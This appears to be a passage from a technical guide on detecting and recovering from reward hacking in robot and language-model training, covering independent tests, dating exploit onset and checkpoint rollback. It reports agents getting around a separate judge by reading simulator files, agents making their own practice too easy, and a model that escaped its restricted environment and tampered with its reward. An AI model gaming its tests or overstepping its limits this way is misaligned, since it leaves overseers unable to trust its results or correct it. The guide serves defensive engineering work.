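A test protects against reward hacking only if the learner cannot influence it. In *SEAR*'s main simulated experiments, a separate judge held the grading rules and the starting situations for the final test, and it ignored any success the control program reported. Some agents still got around this, for instance by reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

A learner can also make its own tests too easy, even when the scoring is correct. On real robots, Wang, Li and colleagues let agents stop practising a task after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that mark, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten scenes set up by a person, and two succeeded in only four. The agents had reset the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, 10 of one agent's 64 practice starts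 required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. An engineer should therefore choose the starting positions for a robot's gate tests rather than leave them to its reset routine.

When the reward rises while an independent test gets worse, the guide *What Broke & Why* recommends checking the separate parts of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour. For the robot, that means watching the episodes in which the sensor and camera disagree most, plus a few chosen at random, because both measures can be wrong in the same way.

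People can still dismiss a correct warning. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use because of problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

### Dating the onset

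After finding that a policy exploits its reward, the engineer has to restore a checkpoint from before it learned the exploit. The return does not show when the policy learned it, because the return rose both before and after.

The engineer can find when the swaying began by running old checkpoints again with the independent measure. If the walking robot saves a checkpoint every six minutes, it has 720 from the last three days. The engineer can test the middle one, continue with the earlier half if the robot sways or the later half if it does not, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, and with five camera episodes per test, they take ten minutes of walking in total. The search works only if the swaying continued once it had started.

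Wang, Hao and colleagues tried to date the onset from training records alone. They first set each run's reference date as the step at which the gap between total reward and quality score had grown and the planted feature had become common in high-scoring answers. Different thresholds gave a range of possible dates. A language-model agent then compared early and late answers without seeing the separate quality scores or the planted bonus. It guessed what the shortcut was and narrowed down when it appeared.

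| Training data and rewarded feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, answer format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical questions, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Medical questions, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical questions, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

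These estimates are close enough to be useful, but four of the six are later than the reference date. Restoring the checkpoint just before a late estimate could bring back a policy that already uses the shortcut. The reference dates are also somewhat late for choosing a checkpoint, since they are set only once the shortcut is common. Going back a further 100 steps would have been safer in these runs. Simpler monitors, which scored each step's answers in isolation, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

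*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploit a loophole. In 325 training runs on programming problems, onset varied substantially even between runs with identical settings, so the onset in one run can't be assumed for the next. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the typical onset for a larger model with an error of about 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Such a forecast could help an engineer decide when to audit most often, but onset is far too late for choosing a checkpoint, because at least half of the attempts already exploit the loophole by then.

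### Losing good learning or keeping bad

When reward exploitation is detected late, a rollback also discards useful learning, because the policy usually keeps learning useful things after the exploitation starts. Suppose the robot began to sway on Monday and learned to climb ramps on Tuesday. If the engineer notices the swaying on Thursday, restoring a checkpoint saved before it began removes both behaviours. Anthropic faced a harder version of this trade-off with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model whose tendency to hack rewards went undetected until late in training.

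Another option is to repair the sensor and continue training from Thursday's weights. Swaying would then earn no reward, so further training should gradually remove it while the robot keeps its skill on ramps. The engineer can track the swaying on camera and roll back if it takes too long to fade.

This is riskier for language models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed hacking may push a model towards forms that are harder to notice. The hacking may also spread to other tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with known loopholes or a record of reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The model from before this training and several publicly available models misbehaved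 less. Ordinary training has a smaller share of flawed tasks, so a few days of it would probably do less harm.

A compromise is to restore the old weights but keep the newer data. *Learning to Fold* describes doing this to free a folding robot from bad habits. It also reports that the robot policy $\pi^*_{0.6}$ is trained this way systematically, with every round restarting from the same baseline checkpoint. After reward hacking, however, the stored rewards are wrong, so the engineer first has to recalculate them from camera recordings and remove any episodes that weren't recorded. The critic must also come from before the reward hacking began, because the later critic rates swaying highly.

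Frequent checks reduce the number of updates at stake in this choice. Five camera episodes every hour would take up less than 2% of the robot's time. If the swaying shows up at the first check after it begins, a rollback loses only about ten updates.
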